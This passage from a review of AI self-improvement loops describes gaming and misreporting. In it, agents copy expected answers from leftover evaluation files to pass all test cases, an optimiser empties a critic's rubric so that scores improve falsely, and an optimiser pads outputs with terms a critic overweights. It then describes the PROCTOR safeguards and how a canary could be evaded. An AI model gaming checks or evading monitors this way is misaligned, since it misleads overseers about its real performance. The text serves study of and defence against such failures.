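| Sheng and colleagues, criteria only | Choice of criteria | All, indirectly | Improved in runs of up to 1,500 steps |
| Fan and colleagues | Reward and replacement of the critic | All | 1.5 points above the answer key alone |

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

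Researchers mostly study these loops on tasks with known answers, because otherwise they couldn't measure the result. It is less clear whether the skills carry over to other tasks. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, a critic trained only on benchmark tests couldn't predict whether users would keep an agent's code.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) examined the same question for policies. It compared Qwen3 models trained with programs that check answers to others trained with reward models. All of them did about equally well on tests with checkable answers, but the models trained with checking programs did far worse on open-ended tests. The open-ended tests were scored by a judge model, which might favour the style that reward models teach, but scores from a second judge from another company also showed the difference. A critic's skill may carry over better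 than a policy's, since recognising a gap in an argument could be useful in both mathematics and essays. To test this, Moonshot or another developer would need to compare the critic's verdicts on essays with human verdicts, before and after training the critic on checkable tasks.

RLME is a more hopeful example. The researchers trained a model on reading comprehension with two rewards, one for matching the answer key and one for the model's own verdict on whether the passage supported the answer. They then tested it on passages that contradict common knowledge. It answered 70.4% of those questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for a model trained only with the answer key. So the model learned from self-judgement to rely on the passage, and this carried over to unfamiliar questions. But it did worse than the answer-key model on the kinds of questions used in training, with an average accuracy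 of 57.0% compared with 62.1%. On one set that requires reasoning with numbers, it scored 24.2% compared with 50.7%.

### How a loop can fail even with labels

Outside labels help only if the loop compares them with the right thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that improved prompts for reviewing contracts and assessing code. A language-model optimiser rewrote each prompt, and the loop kept the version with the best score, leaving the models' weights unchanged.

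In an early prototype, the optimiser was rewriting the prompt for a critic that rated code from 1 to 5, and one rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The critic then stopped giving ratings in the expected form, and the program reading its output silently filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original critic's scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the empty rubric.

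In another example, agents reviewing contracts could open files left over from earlier evaluations. They copied the expected answers from these files and passed all 47 test cases. Without access to the files, the score was 32 out of 47, or 68%. A badly written test case exposed the cheating because it required flagging an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would support.

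An optimiser can also find a critic's weaknesses without access to the answers. One critic compared an agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding violations.

Tuning the critic had a similar problem. The code critic agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Overfitting could explain the gap, but so could the source of the ratings. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their ratings had labelled the other 39. If the engineers rated the same 15 directories used for tuning, the critic may have matched their ratings better than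 the model's.

The labels themselves can also be wrong, and a wrong label can mislead a loop just as a lenient critic can. In one case, a fault in importing human feedback marked some contract clauses as acceptable when the reviewers had said they weren't. When the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the loop counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

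### Checks that overrule the judge

Wahi's response was PROCTOR, a system that gives each model a limited role. One model diagnoses why the agent failed, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft. None of them has tools or can see the held-out cases. Only a coordinating agent can run evaluations or apply a change. So no model can write, approve and apply a change by itself. But the models all come from one family, so they may share blind spots.

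A change has to pass three stages, starting with the cheapest:

keep a change = mechanical checks pass AND the Teacher approves AND the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall

The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and added examples. They also search the new prompt for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that it still works and specifies the same output format. The Teacher can't approve a change that fails any of these checks. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a similar precaution for rewards. Its method tests each reward against counterexamples, accepts repairs only if they still pass the earlier cases, and then freezes the reward during use.

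These checks, like making a critic commit to its own answer first, constrain the models instead of asking them to be careful. Wahi saw a similar difference when tuning the code critic. Rewriting its instructions four times did not improve agreement, but making it give its reasons before its score raised exact matches from 23 to 28 out of 54 directories. The original prompt had already achieved 25, so the net gain was only three.

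PROCTOR also sets aside some cases before optimisation begins. The coordinating agent sees only the overall pass rate on these cases, which makes it harder for the optimiser to fit them. If the score rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones, the optimiser may be overfitting. Another safeguard uses *canaries*, cases with expected answers that no honest agent would give, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. This works even if nobody has anticipated how the agent might cheat.

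Running the cases uses most of the tokens. In one run on 100 cases, the evaluation took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing, drafting and grading took about 15,000.

### What still gets through

Wahi reports that the safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes over about 50 rounds of optimisation. Six of these had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only running the agent on labelled cases revealed the problem, because nothing in the text of those six changes showed it.

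The Teacher has the same weaknesses as other critics, and it reads text written to win its approval. The optimiser gets up to three attempts and keeps the earlier objections between them, so a draft that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or may just suit the Teacher better. The search for forbidden instructions catches only wording that its author anticipated, and an agent could get past a canary by failing it deliberately. Wahi also found that the optimiser's instructions allowed more edits and examples than the mechanical checks did, so some drafts that followed the instructions failed the checks.

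The evidence for PROCTOR is one author's account of systems that outsiders can't inspect. The ten sets of test cases were small, mostly under 20 cases each, and Wahi ran each evaluation once. The best evidence that improvements carried over to held-out cases comes from the set of 100, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and repeating an evaluation could change the result by one case.

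The count of 13 also includes the emptied rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that the loop adopted that prompt and a person caught it later. So the total probably overstates what the automatic safeguards stopped.
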